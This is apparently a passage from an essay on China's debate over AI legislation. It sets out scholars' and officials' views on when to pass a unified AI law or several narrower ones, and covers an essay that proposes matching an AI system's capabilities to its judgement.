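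Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends this slow pace in the same interview. Zhi wants regulators to make narrow rules for urgent problems first, and the legislature to pass a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. Zhi argues that uses of AI differ so much between industries that a general law written now might end up as a set of empty principles. In the meantime, national legislators can learn what works from court cases and local experiments. Zhi thinks the right moment depends on how well legislators understand the technology's development, its practical uses and the existing rules.

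These conditions are sensible, but they have no natural end point, because AI keeps changing and legislators will never understand it completely. Zhi's own programme for the next three to five years needs a stronger legal basis than the Interim Measures have. Zhi wants clear rules on training data and liability for harm, and wants to move algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. A new copyright exception needs a statute or a State Council regulation, and only the legislature can rewrite the general rules of civil liability. Zhi therefore disagrees with those who want a statute sooner mostly about timing and whether to pass one law or several.

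Zhi's advice on content shows how easily "equal weight" can become a preference for development. Zhi starts from the unity of development and security but says the law should emphasize innovation, with tolerance for mistakes and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. But Zhi also recommends strict limits on the use of personal information and protection against algorithmic discrimination.

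Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Chen that the law should concentrate on a framework with two parts. One would direct everyone in the industry to important social values and interests, and the other would settle who decides what and by which procedure. Dai's proposal is closer than Zhi's to the dual structure Long outlined in 2019, and its procedural part would supply something that Article 3 lacks. Yao Xu of Fudan University prefers legislation in small, fast steps, according to an interview with *Southern People Weekly* republished by CGAIG, a Shanghai centre for AI governance.

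Li Shuguang, a colleague of Shi's, wants a basic AI law soon. Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice, which vets bills for the State Council, also told a conference in Beijing in autumn 2026 that China should advance AI-related law, *Beijing News* reported. That could mean one statute or a series of narrower ones.

*中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that legislators who work from a list of risks treat AI as a single thing and regulate out of anxiety. The essay splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能, the power to do things, and 智, the judgement to do them well. It traces many risks to a mismatch between the two and argues that the law should match both to the task. An agent that can move a customer's money but cannot recognise fraud would be a mismatch, while a chatbot with equally poor judgement but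 no access to the account could do less damage. Such matching would give "classified and graded" supervision a principle that the Interim Measures do not provide, though regulators would first need a reliable way to measure judgement.

Long's own words do not show which side Long would take in the current dispute over whether to regulate AI through one general statute or many narrow rules. The 2019 abstract concerns the aims of AI legislation, one economic and one social, and legislators could pursue both under either approach. Its mention of a new era in science and technology law may suggest support for a general statute, but Long wrote it six years before the dispute.
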